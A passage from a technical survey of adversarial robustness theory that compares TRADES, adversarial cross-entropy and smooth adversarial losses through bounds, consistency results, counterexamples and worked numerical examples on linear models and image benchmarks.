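Now suppose the attacker tries to raise the squared error against the label instead. If the clean residual is r = y − w·x, the attacker pushes the prediction further from y, and the error becomes (|r| + 0.5)².

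| Residual r | Clean squared error | Squared output change | Adversarial squared error | Increase caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 2.25 |

In general the adversarial squared error is r² + 2ε‖w‖|r| + ε²‖w‖². The middle term multiplies the model's error |r| by its sensitivity ‖w‖, so an analyst can't study fit and robustness separately. This term penalises large weights most on badly fitted examples.

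The label-based problem is still manageable. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) analyses this same setting, with a quadratic loss and a 2-norm budget. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) proves that the adversarial risk, meaning the average loss over all possible data, is convex when the inputs are Gaussian. It therefore has no local minima that could trap an optimiser. The average also has a closed form. If the clean error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average adversarial squared error is

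$$s^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;s\,\varepsilon\|w\|_2 + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

With s = 1 and the weights above, this is 1 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 2.05. In *Robust Linear Regression* (2023), the attacker can also change x but not y, and the later results rely on an analytic formula for the adversarial risk.

The entanglement comes from the curvature of the loss, not from the attacker's use of the label. A squared error or a cross-entropy rises faster when the prediction is already bad, so the damage from a fixed change in output depends on where the prediction started. If the loss is the absolute error instead, the attack raises it from |r| to |r| + ε‖w‖. The increase is the same at every input, so the loss splits into fit plus penalty even though the attacker uses the label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, recall a similar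 result for an attacker who has one shared budget for the whole data matrix. If a norm of the residuals measures the error, robust regression is ordinary regression plus a penalty on the weights.

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) subtracts the ordinary risk from the adversarial risk and studies the remainder. It finds this remainder "more difficult to interpret" for general losses, including cross-entropy, and gives that as a primary reason for restricting the analysis to the absolute difference |u − y| between prediction and label. This loss is easier to analyse than cross-entropy, but it still depends on the label.

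### Estimating an unknown function under attack

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, ask how well any method could do if an attacker perturbs future inputs. The data follow Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is an unknown function and ξ is noise that averages zero. The analysis is nonparametric, which means that it assumes no formula for f, only a degree of smoothness. The training data are clean. Peng and Yang measure an estimate f̂ by its adversarial risk

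$$R_q(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{X'\in A(X)}\big|\hat f(X')-f(X)\big|^q$$

where A(X) is the perturbation set. The comparison is with the true function value f(X), not with the observed label Y. For q = 2, this corresponds to an attacker who doesn't know Y in advance and picks the input that raises the expected squared error most. Cross-entropy adversarial training assumes an attacker who knows the label. In image classification the two assumptions often nearly coincide, since a person who looks at a picture can usually tell its class.

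Leaving the noise out of the target loses little. Peng and Yang show that the worst absolute error against Y is on average at most R₁ plus the average size of the noise. An estimator with low risk against f is therefore also robust against observed labels, up to an error that no estimator could remove.

The same risk is close to the TRADES objective. Let T be the squared-error version of TRADES with β = 1, that is, the average clean squared error against Y plus the average of the largest squared output change. With σ² for the average squared noise, Peng and Yang prove

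$$\tfrac15\,(T-\sigma^2)\;\le\; R_2\;\le\; 2\,(T-\sigma^2)$$

The upper bound comes from splitting f̂(X′) − f(X) into the output change f̂(X′) − f̂(X) and the clean error f̂(X) − f(X), and then using (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². The lower bound combines two inequalities. The worst error in the perturbation set is at least the clean error, because the set contains the clean input. It is also at least half the range of outputs over the set, because the worst error is smallest when the true value is in the middle of that range. Weighting these inequalities by one fifth and four fifths gives the lower bound.

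Two single-input examples show that neither constant can be improved. If the clean error is 0.5 and the attacker can push the prediction another 0.5 away from the truth, the squared adversarial error is 1 and the TRADES-style sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the ratio of the error to the sum is 2. If instead the truth is 0, the clean prediction is 0.5, and the attacker can move it anywhere down to −0.5, the worst squared error is still 0.25 but the sum is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the ratio is one fifth. The sum is larger here because the output-change penalty counts the whole movement, including the part that brings the prediction closer to the truth.

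Peng and Yang study how fast the error falls as data accumulate, and a constant factor doesn't affect that rate. But a possible tenfold spread matters a great deal to anyone choosing between two trained networks. The equivalence also covers squared error at β = 1, not the KL divergence at β = 6.

For the best possible estimator in the worst case, they find that the risk is, up to constant factors,

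$$r^{\,q\min(1,s)} + n^{-qs/(2s+d)}$$

for any finite q. Here r is the greatest distance the attacker can move an input, n the number of training examples, d the number of input values and s the smoothness of f. At s = 1 or below, s limits how sharply f can change over short distances, and larger values also restrict its derivatives. The second term is the familiar cost of learning a smooth function from noisy data, and the attack adds only the first. With one input value, s = 1 and n = 1,000, the two terms are equal at r = 0.1. Weaker attacks leave the rate as it was without an attacker, and stronger ones determine it.

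The choice of target simplifies the proof. Peng and Yang split the error |f̂(X′) − f(X)| into the estimator's error at the perturbed point, |f̂(X′) − f(X′)|, and the change in the true function, |f(X′) − f(X)|. The change in the true function doesn't depend on the estimator, and the smoothness assumption bounds it directly. The estimator's error is harder to bound, because a small average error isn't enough. An estimator could be badly wrong at individual points that don't affect the average but lie so close together that an attacker can reach one from any input.

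Peng and Yang reach the optimal rate with an estimator that fits small polynomials to nearby training points and widens the neighbourhood when r is large. The estimator doesn't use adversarial training, and whether adversarial training also reaches the rate is an open question. The rate is also of little use for images. With d = 3,072, s = 1 and 50,000 examples, the data term for q = 2 is 0.993, barely below its value for a single example. Linear regression has far fewer parameters to estimate. Peng and Yang report that, in that setting, Xing and colleagues proved in 2021 that a ridge estimator is optimal against 2-norm attacks on Gaussian inputs if its penalty depends on the attack's size.

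### What theorists gain

Kumano and colleagues use the output change to study deep networks with random weights, which model the start of training. ReLU networks are piecewise linear because each unit passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so each input x has its own exact Jacobian J(x). The output change within the budget ε is therefore at most ε times the largest operator norm of J(x) over all inputs. The operator norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, and it equals the largest singular value when both input and output are measured in the 2-norm.

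If the network is very wide, they show, the entries of J(x) behave like independent Gaussian variables with variance ω^L/d, where L is the number of layers and ω depends on the size of the weights. This turns the bound into an explicit formula:

$$\text{largest output change} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,c\,\omega^{L/2}$$

The constant c depends on the norms. For 2-norms it is 1 + √(K/d), where K is the number of outputs and d the number of inputs, or about 1.06 for the dimensions of CIFAR-10. With the maximum norm on both sides it is √(2d/π), about 44. From this formula, Kumano and colleagues derive how the weights shrink during early training and show that deep, narrow networks without shortcut connections become untrainable. A cross-entropy would add the factor p − y, so the expression would depend on the outputs and labels as well as on J(x). Even with the simpler loss, they say the nested layers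 make the analysis hard.

Roth and colleagues prove that training on the distance between clean and perturbed logits is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of the Jacobian if the perturbation set lies inside a region where the network is linear and the attack takes very large steps before projecting back. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with a penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value at each training image were as robust to a ten-step gradient attack as adversarially trained networks. A penalty on the norms of the weight matrices, which doesn't depend on the data, barely helped. AutoAttack didn't exist when they first reported this, so the evidence that the two methods match depends on the strength of the ten-step attack.

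*H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) bounds the adversarial squared error by the clean squared error plus a constant ν times the largest output change. If predictions and labels all lie between −B and B, ν can be 4B, because the difference between the two squared errors is (a − b)(a + b), where a and b are the errors at the perturbed and clean inputs. The factor a − b is the output change, and a + b can't exceed 4B in size. The resulting penalty doesn't depend on the label, but the bound is loose. With B = 1, an output change of 0.5 and a perfectly fitted clean input, the squared error increases by 0.25, while the bound allows an increase of 2.

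### Where the advantage disappears

An output-change penalty is zero for a constant function, so it can't replace the fit term. In linear regression that function is w = 0, and the ridge solution approaches it as β grows. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the same limit in classification, where the solution tends towards a classifier that labels every input positive as the weight on the divergence increases. Any useful analysis therefore has to include the fit term, which in TRADES is a cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues include it by splitting the robust error into clean error and boundary error and bounding each with its own loss.

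For linear classifiers with two classes, the cross-entropy has no disadvantage at all. Write the label as +1 or −1 and the score as w·x + b. The worst perturbation lowers the margin, which is the label times the score, by exactly ε‖w‖\*. The adversarial loss is therefore

$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)\big)$$

This is the ordinary logistic loss with a reduced margin. It holds for every ε and is convex in w and b.

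With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1 again, the attack on an input with a score of 2 raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.201 if the label is +1, and from 2.127 to 2.579 if the label is −1.

The KL divergence for this classifier also has a closed form, but it isn't convex in w. The attacker can move the score from 2 down to 1.5 or up to 2.5, which gives divergences of 0.0149 and 0.0116. Moving towards the decision boundary always gives the larger divergence. Multiplying all the weights by four raises the score to 8 and lets the attacker lower it to 6, but the divergence drops to 0.0015. The divergence is also zero when the weights are zero, so it rises and then falls as the weights are scaled up. Even in the simplest classifier, then, the term that TRADES adds is harder to optimise in theory than adversarial cross-entropy. The squared change in the score is still a ridge penalty, so it is convex.

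With three or more classes, the squared output change is again easier to analyse, at least in the 2-norm. For a linear classifier, maximising it is an exact singular-value problem, while the worst cross-entropy generally has no closed form. But most experiments use a maximum-norm budget, and finding the largest 2-norm change in the output is then NP-hard, even for a linear network. Roth and colleagues list which operator norms can be computed efficiently. Kumano and colleagues have no bound for exactly the three pairs of norms that are NP-hard. The largest change in any single logit is easy to find, because it is the largest sum of absolute values in a row of J. The first-order growth of the cross-entropy is also easy to find, because it needs only the absolute values of one gradient, which a single forward and backward pass provides.

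The clean prediction can also make analysis harder. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) uses a bound on test error that depends on the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. For cross-entropy adversarial training, the curvature in the last layer's weights depends only on the network's features and probabilities at the perturbed image. For TRADES, the curvature has an additional term because the weights also affect the clean prediction that serves as the target. The paper removes this term by blocking gradients through the clean logits in the KL loss, which also made training more stable. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) similarly needs a new assumption to extend a bound on gradient stability from adversarial cross-entropy to TRADES.

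Label-based losses have convergence theorems too. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that standard adversarial training reaches a small robust training loss ε for two-layer ReLU networks if the width is a large enough polynomial in d and n/ε, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of examples. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) treats the attack as any rule that maps an input to a point in its perturbation set. This covers both adversarial training and ordinary training, where the rule returns the clean input. This approach needs no formula for the inner maximum, so it works even though the loss entangles fit and robustness. These results explain how very wide networks can fit their training data robustly, but not how a loss affects the shape of the fitted function, for which the Jacobian formulas are more useful.

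### How small is small enough?

All the expansions assume that the logits change linearly across the perturbation set, and those for KL and cross-entropy also replace the softmax with a local approximation. For example, when an attack moves the prediction from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the true KL divergence is 0.208, but the quadratic formula gives 0.172, about a sixth too low. This error comes from approximating the softmax, so it occurs even if the network is perfectly linear.

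Real networks are also nonlinear. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) develops its theory for a quadratic loss, then extends it to cross-entropy, and notes that one of its lemmas fails if ε isn't small enough. Roth and colleagues measured the nonlinearity on CIFAR-10 by comparing a network's features at perturbed inputs with the prediction from its Jacobian. Ordinarily trained networks quickly departed from the linear prediction as perturbations grew, while networks trained adversarially or with the singular-value penalty stayed close to it up to the perturbation size used in training. Roth and colleagues conclude that their equivalence holds at practical radii, although the proof covers only a single linear region. The linear approximation is therefore most accurate for networks that are already robust, and least accurate early in training, when it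 is needed to explain how networks become robust.

Robust networks aren't fully linear at these radii either. Twenty steps of PGD cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network about ten percentage points further than FGSM did. If the loss were linear across the perturbation set, FGSM would have found the exact maximum in one step.

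## What has been proved about minimising each loss?

Adversarial cross-entropy and the TRADES loss are both minimised in place of robust error, the probability that some permitted change to an input produces a wrong answer. Both losses give an upper bound on robust error, so a classifier with a low loss also has a low robust error. Consistency is a stronger property, which requires the classifier with the lowest loss to also have the lowest achievable robust error. Neither loss is consistent in general.

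### Splitting the robust error

Zhang and colleagues start with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of a score f(x). An attacker can win in two ways. If the classifier already gets x wrong, the attacker can leave it alone, because x belongs to its own perturbation set. If the classifier gets x right, the attacker needs a point in the set where the score has the opposite sign. Only one of these can be true of any input, so the probabilities add:

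$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Natural error, R_nat, is one minus the clean accuracy. Boundary error, R_bdy, is the probability that the classifier classifies x correctly but x lies within ε of the decision boundary. The identity is exact and holds for any number of classes if a change of predicted class replaces the change of sign.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its natural error is therefore 12.86% and its robust error is at least 55.96%, so its boundary error is at least 43.10%. More than three quarters of its known failures are images that it classifies correctly without perturbation.

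### The striped example

Reducing one of the two parts can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues draw a single input x uniformly between 0 and 1 and divide that interval into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between −1 and +1. They compare the Bayes classifier, which always predicts the more probable label (here, the correct one), with the all-one classifier, which predicts +1 everywhere.

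| | Bayes classifier | All-one classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes, and every point is within 0.05 of an edge of its stripe. An attacker can therefore push every input into a stripe with the other label, and the Bayes classifier fails everywhere. The all-one classifier has no decision boundary to cross, so it fails only on the half of the inputs it already gets wrong.

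No classifier has a robust error below one half here. When a point x lies in one stripe and x + ε lies in the next, the two points have opposite labels. A classifier robust at both would have to give x + ε both labels, so it can be robust at no more than one point in each such pair.

The example depends on an attacker who can change an input's true label. Some critics see this as a fault in the definition of robust error. The TRADES solution approaches the all-one classifier as β grows and the Bayes classifier as β goes to zero.

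### Classification calibration

The natural error has a well-developed theory, and the TRADES theorem borrows from it. Let φ be a surrogate loss that depends on the margin α = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. If the label at some x is +1 with probability η, a score of α has an average loss of

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

The loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever η isn't one half, the best score of the wrong sign has a strictly higher average loss than the best score overall. Without this property, a classifier could reach the lowest possible loss and still predict the less probable label.

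For the logistic loss log₂(1 + e^−α) with η = 0.8, the best score is log 4, about 1.39, which gives an average loss of 0.722 bits. The best score that does not favour the more probable label is zero, which gives an average loss of 1 bit, or 0.278 bits more. Predicting the less probable label at this input raises the error by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The ψ-transform relates these two quantities, so ψ(0.6) = 0.278. Formally, ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds the difference in loss. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α), the difference in loss equals the difference in error, so ψ(θ) = θ.

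Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that if a classifier's surrogate loss is ε above the minimum, its natural error is at most ψ⁻¹(ε) above the minimum, where ψ is a function determined by the surrogate loss. For example, if a classifier's logistic loss is 0.01 bits above the minimum, its natural error is at most about 0.12 above the minimum.

### The upper bound behind TRADES

Write R_φ(f) for the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and mark the lowest value that any classifier can reach with a star. Theorem 3.1 in the TRADES paper states that

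$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B(x)}\phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

The inequality holds for every data distribution, every classifier and every λ > 0, provided that φ is calibrated and non-negative and φ(0) ≥ 1. The proof has four steps.

1. By the decomposition, the left side is the excess natural error plus the boundary error.
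2. Calibration bounds the excess natural error by the ψ⁻¹ term.
3. The boundary error counts only the inputs near the boundary that the classifier gets right. Counting all inputs near the boundary can only increase the total.
4. An input is near the boundary when some x′ in its perturbation set makes f(x′)f(x) negative. The usual losses are at least 1 for a negative argument, so the largest φ in the set is at least as large as this count.

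The label drops out in step 3, so TRADES can search for perturbations without it. However, dropping the label makes the bound count misclassified inputs near the boundary twice.

The theorem compares the robust error of f with the best natural error, not with the best robust error. In the striped example, the best natural error is 0 and every classifier has a robust error of at least one half, so the right side can't fall below one half. A small right side guarantees that a classifier is robust, but the theorem doesn't prove that the classifier with the smallest right side is the most robust one.

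Adversarial cross-entropy has a more direct bound. On each example, cross-entropy in bits is at least the 0-1 error, so the average worst-case cross-entropy is at least the robust error. Zhang and colleagues object that this bound might be loose on complex problems and doesn't separate accuracy from robustness.

### How tight is it?

Theorem 3.2 gives a matching lower bound for losses that fall to zero as the margin grows. For any θ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the robust error exceeds the best natural error by θ and the two sides of the bound agree as closely as one likes. No smaller right side would therefore hold for every distribution and classifier.

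The proof that the bound is tight uses a rather special case, in which the labels lean towards +1 at two input points and the classifier gives a negative score everywhere. With the logistic loss and η = 0.8, a tiny negative score reproduces the calibration example, where the excess error is 0.6, the excess loss is 0.278, and ψ relates them exactly. Since the score never changes sign, no perturbation can change the predicted label, and a small enough λ makes the robustness term vanish. The excess error is therefore all natural error, with no adversarial examples, so the proof doesn't show how closely the robustness term follows the boundary error on real data.

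Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound numerically. They trained a small convolutional network to tell 1s from 3s on MNIST, using the hinge loss and ε = 0.1, and approximated the worst perturbations with 20 steps of PGD. A network trained normally made no errors on the task, so they set the best natural error and the best loss to zero. The bound in the table is the robust error plus the difference they report.

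| λ | Robust error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57% | 1.24% |
| 3 | 0.59% | 1.18% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 1.31% |
| 5 | 0.66% | 1.25% |

They call the differences very small, and at about 0.6 percentage points they are, in absolute terms. But the bound is about twice the robust error in every row. Robust error on this task is also near zero, so the results are weak evidence about CIFAR-10, where robust error is around one half.

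### From the theorem to the algorithm

Several steps from Theorem 3.1 to the loss that people train with are heuristic.

Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and rely on λ to compensate. Dropping it makes no difference with the hinge loss, but with the logistic loss ψ⁻¹ is steep near zero. When the clean loss is 0.01 bits above its minimum, a small further cut to it reduces the bound about six times as much as an equal cut to the robustness term. The two cuts count equally when the clean loss is 0.278 bits above its minimum. A fixed weight can't reproduce this change. For a well-fitted classifier, the theorem gives more weight to the clean loss, whereas the usual β = 6 gives more weight to robustness.

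They also move λ from inside φ to outside it, which changes what the loss penalises. Suppose the clean score is 2 and the attack changes it to 1, which keeps the class, or to −1, which flips it. The penalties below use the logistic loss in bits.

| Score at x′ | λ = 1 | λ = 1/6 inside φ | λ = 1/6 outside φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.00001 | 1.10 |
| −1 | 3.07 | 17.3 | 18.4 |

Both versions penalise the flip heavily. A stable answer has almost no penalty with λ inside, but its penalty grows sixfold with λ outside. Moving the weight outside preserves the upper bound if β is at least 1, because a larger multiple of an upper bound is still an upper bound, but it becomes looser.

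The extension to many classes is also heuristic. Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, later proved a bound for any number of classes:

$$R_{\text{rob}} \le \Pr\big[F(X)\ne Y\big] + \Pr\big[F(X)\ne F(z(X)) \text{ and } p_Y(z(X)) < \tfrac12\big]$$

Here F is the predicted class and z(X) is a point in the perturbation set that changes the prediction, if there is one. With two classes, the condition on p_Y removes the double counting, so the bound equals the robust error. With more classes, some double counting remains. For example, an image of a frog that the network classifies as a cat, and as a dog after an attack, counts in both terms. To get a trainable loss, Yang and colleagues replace the change of class with the KL divergence and the condition on p_Y with the weight 2(1 − p_y(x′)).

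The KL divergence introduces another gap, both here and in the usual implementation of TRADES. If an attack moves a two-class prediction from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted class changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. Multiplying by β = 6 gives 0.005, whereas an upper bound on the change of class would have to be at least 1. The cross-entropy between the two predictions, which appears in the TRADES paper's formula, is just above 1 bit, so it is large enough. The usual implementation therefore avoids the unwanted push towards confidence but loses the inequality that motivated the method.

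### Does the lowest loss give the lowest robust error?

Let H be the set of models that training searches over, such as all linear classifiers or all networks with a given architecture. A loss is H-consistent for robust error if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers in H whose average loss approaches the lowest value in H also has robust error that approaches the lowest value in H. The definition fixes H because training never searches over all possible functions.

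Without an attacker, cross-entropy behaves well. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved a bound that simplifies, when H contains the best possible classifier, to

$$R_{0/1}(h) - R^*_{0/1} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\big(R_{\text{CE}}(h) - R^*_{\text{CE}}\big)}$$

where R_0/1 is the ordinary error rate and R_CE the average cross-entropy in natural logarithms. A cross-entropy within 0.01 of the best therefore puts the error rate within 0.14 of the best.

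This no longer holds in general when an attacker can perturb the inputs. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) studies H-calibration, which requires the same property at each input separately. It proves, under general assumptions, that convex losses are not H-calibrated for generalised linear models and one-layer ReLU networks, and neither are losses that take the worst case of a convex loss over the perturbation set. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) applies this result to adversarial cross-entropy. Because adversarial cross-entropy is a worst-case convex loss, minimising it over H may not minimise the robust error over H.

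The average adversarial logistic loss can be lower for a less robust classifier, as an example with a single ambiguous input x shows. Let the label be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the score be w·x with w of length 1, and let the attacker move x by up to 0.1, which changes the score by up to 0.1 either way. If the decision boundary passes through x, the clean score is 0 and the attacker can always cause a misclassification, so the robust error is 1. The average adversarial loss is 1.07 bits. If the clean score is 0.5, the classifier is wrong under attack only when the label is −1, so the robust error falls to one half. The average loss nevertheless rises to 1.12 bits, because the loss is convex and increases more for label −1 than it decreases for label +1.

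The example rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that training on images goes wrong in this way, because most photographs in CIFAR-10 have one clear label. Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2021 that no continuous loss is consistent with robust error for every distribution, so any positive result needs an assumption about the data. Their proof corrected a claim of consistency published in 2020 by Bao, Scott and Sugiyama.

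### Two problems that defeat TRADES

Awasthi and colleagues' 2023 paper gives two such problems for linear classifiers w·x, with w of length 1 and a 2-norm budget of 0.1. The first is realizable, meaning some classifier in the set has zero robust error.

It has four input points. Two lie near the origin, at (0, −0.109) with label +1 and (0, 0.109) with label −1. The other two lie at distance 1 from the origin, at (0.994, −0.109) with label +1 and (−0.994, 0.109) with label −1. If w points straight down, all four points have a margin of 0.109. The attacker can reduce each margin by at most 0.1, so the robust error is zero.

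The TRADES loss is lower for another direction. The values in the table are for the case where the four points are equally likely and λ = 1, with natural logarithms. The last column is the replacement loss from the same paper.

| Direction of w | Margin, near points | Margin, far points | Robust error | TRADES | Adversarial cross-entropy | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
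| Towards the far positive point | 0.012 | 1.000 | 1/2 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 1.36 |

Turning w towards the far points raises their margin from 0.109 to 1, and the logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow. The near points' margin can never exceed 0.109, so they have little influence on the total loss. No direction with a robust error of zero has a TRADES loss below 1.20. The published proof covers every λ by putting almost all the probability on the far points.

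Adversarial cross-entropy fails in the same way, so the divergence term isn't the cause. The replacement loss succeeds because its clean term is a ramp that falls from 1 at a margin of 0 to 0 at a margin of ρ = 0.109, and larger margins don't reduce it further. The penalty on output change doesn't affect which classifier minimises the loss in this example. When w has length 1, the attacker can move the score by exactly 0.1 whatever the direction of w, so the penalty is 0.92 for every classifier.

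The counterexample also depends on the fixed length of w. If w could grow to length 1,000, pointing it straight down would give an adversarial cross-entropy of about 0.0001, compared with 44 for pointing it towards the far positive point. More generally, a loss that upper-bounds the robust error is enough if training can drive that loss to zero, because the robust error then goes to zero too. Neural networks can scale up their outputs, although weight decay discourages it. The counterexample therefore applies when the model class is too limited to reach a loss near zero. This fairly describes robust training on CIFAR-10, but the counterexample doesn't show how much robustness is lost there.

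In the second problem, no classifier has a robust error of zero. The inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Those in the right half have label +1, those in the lower left quarter have label −1, and those in the upper left quarter have either label with equal probability. The most robust w points 5.7 degrees above the horizontal and has a robust error of 17.3%. Because the inputs are spread evenly, the robustness term in TRADES is the same for every direction, so the direction that minimises the TRADES loss depends only on the clean logistic loss. For every λ, that direction is 18.4 degrees above the horizontal, with a robust error of 20.8%. Minimising the ramp-based loss with ρ = 0.3 gives the most robust direction.

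### Smooth adversarial losses

Awasthi and colleagues call their replacements smooth adversarial losses. They start from the worst-case loss and split it into a clean part and an increase. If φ never falls faster than a slope of μ, the increase is at most μ times the drop in the margin. So for any ν ≥ μ,

$$\max_{x'\in B(x)}\phi\big(y f(x')\big) \;\le\; \phi\big(y f(x)\big) + \nu\,\Big|\,y f(x) - \min_{x'\in B(x)} y f(x')\Big|$$

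With many classes, the clean part sums φ over the differences between the true class's logit and each other logit. The penalty is ν times the largest change, in the 2-norm, of that list of differences. Like TRADES, this loss adds a penalty on the change in output to a clean loss, but it measures the change in logits rather than probabilities. Not every output-divergence loss therefore shares the TRADES form's failure of consistency.

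Awasthi and colleagues' guarantee has the form

$$R_{\text{rob}}(h) - R^*_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; R_{\text{smooth}}(h) - R^*_{\text{ramp}} + M_{\text{ramp}} - M_{\text{rob}}$$

Each starred term is the lowest value within H, and "ramp" is the worst-case version of the ramp loss. The M terms are minimizability gaps. Each gap is the lowest average loss that a single classifier in H can reach, minus the lowest average loss possible if a different classifier in H could be chosen for each input. The theorem covers linear models and common neural networks for a suitable ρ.

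The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it subtracts the best value of the ramp loss. The ramp loss is smaller than the smooth loss, so the right side can stay positive even for the classifier that minimises the smooth loss. The gaps vanish when the problem is realizable and the ramp loss meets a further condition. Awasthi and colleagues defend realizability by noting that a network can reach 100% robust accuracy if it trains on the training and test images together. That shows a large network can fit 60,000 images, but not that it could be robust on every new image.

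The experiments also depart from the theorem. The derivation for c classes requires ν to be at least √(c − 1)/ρ, which is 3 for CIFAR-10 with ρ = 1, but the experiments used ν = 1. They used a squared norm in the penalty and replaced the ramp with a smooth upper bound, which was a logistic loss for CIFAR-10. These are ordinary practical changes, but they leave the trained loss only loosely connected to the theorem, much as with TRADES.

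Awasthi and colleagues named the algorithm PSAL and compared it with TRADES in Gowal and colleagues' tuned setup. They used the same networks and no extra data, and averaged the results over three runs. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 85.34 | 57.90 | 57.05 |
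| | PSAL | 86.63 | 59.01 | 57.46 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 60.56 | 31.39 | 29.93 |
| | PSAL | 62.25 | 34.11 | 30.63 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | TRADES | 93.03 | 61.01 | 57.84 |
| | PSAL | 94.31 | 63.12 | 58.08 |

PSAL's clean accuracy is 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher than that of TRADES. Its lead in robust accuracy is smaller and shrinks under the stronger attack, from 1.1 points to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.1 to 0.2 on SVHN. The AutoAttack figures have standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points across runs, so the SVHN difference is close to noise. The results don't show that consistency produced the improvement, because PSAL also uses a different clean loss from TRADES and compares logits instead of probabilities.

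Mao and colleagues (2023) extend the approach to a family they call comp-sum losses, which includes cross-entropy. One of the resulting losses is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean input, with logits divided by ρ, plus the same penalty on logit differences. This loss is even closer to TRADES and has a guarantee of the same type, up to a constant factor. Their algorithm, which used a different loss from the family, beat TRADES on CIFAR-10 by at least 0.6 points under AutoAttack on each of three network sizes, again with higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with WRN-70-16, the gains over TRADES were 1.12 points in robust accuracy and 2.54 in clean accuracy. The derivation again needs ν to be at least 3 for ten classes with ρ = 1, but Mao and colleagues also set both to 1.

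Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), brings this line of work together. It gives the strongest form of the negative result, which is that worst-case convex losses have no non-trivial H-consistency bound for robust error under mild assumptions that most model classes satisfy. Giving up convexity isn't sufficient, because the worst-case sigmoid loss, which isn't convex, also has no such bound without further assumptions about the data. The thesis does prove bounds for the worst-case ramp loss and the smooth losses built on it. Under further assumptions about the data, such as a limit on how ambiguous the labels are, it proves stronger guarantees, including a bound for the sigmoid loss.

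### The attacker has a surrogate problem too

All of these bounds assume that the inner maximisation finds the point with the highest loss, but the network need not misclassify that point. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with K classes. With K = 10, suppose the true class is the first and the attacker can reach two points, A and B.

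| Point | Prediction | Predicted class | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.11, 0.09, and 0.10 for each of the other eight) | true class | 2.21 |
| B | (0.49, 0.51, and 0 for the rest) | wrong class | 0.71 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A, where the network is unsure but right, and misses the successful attack at B. In training, the weight update then raises the true class's probability at A and doesn't directly correct the error at B.

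The reason is that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so minimising it pushes the error down, but maximising it needn't push the error up. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost log 10 = 2.30, and a wrong one can have as little as log 2 = 0.69. Between those values, you can't tell from the loss whether the attack succeeded. This problem doesn't arise with two classes, because the ranges don't overlap.

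If the true maximum of the cross-entropy over the perturbation set is below 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability everywhere in the set, and no attack can succeed. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that using a surrogate voids all guarantees on robustness. But the guarantee does not cover images with a higher maximum, which include all the images on which a network is vulnerable.

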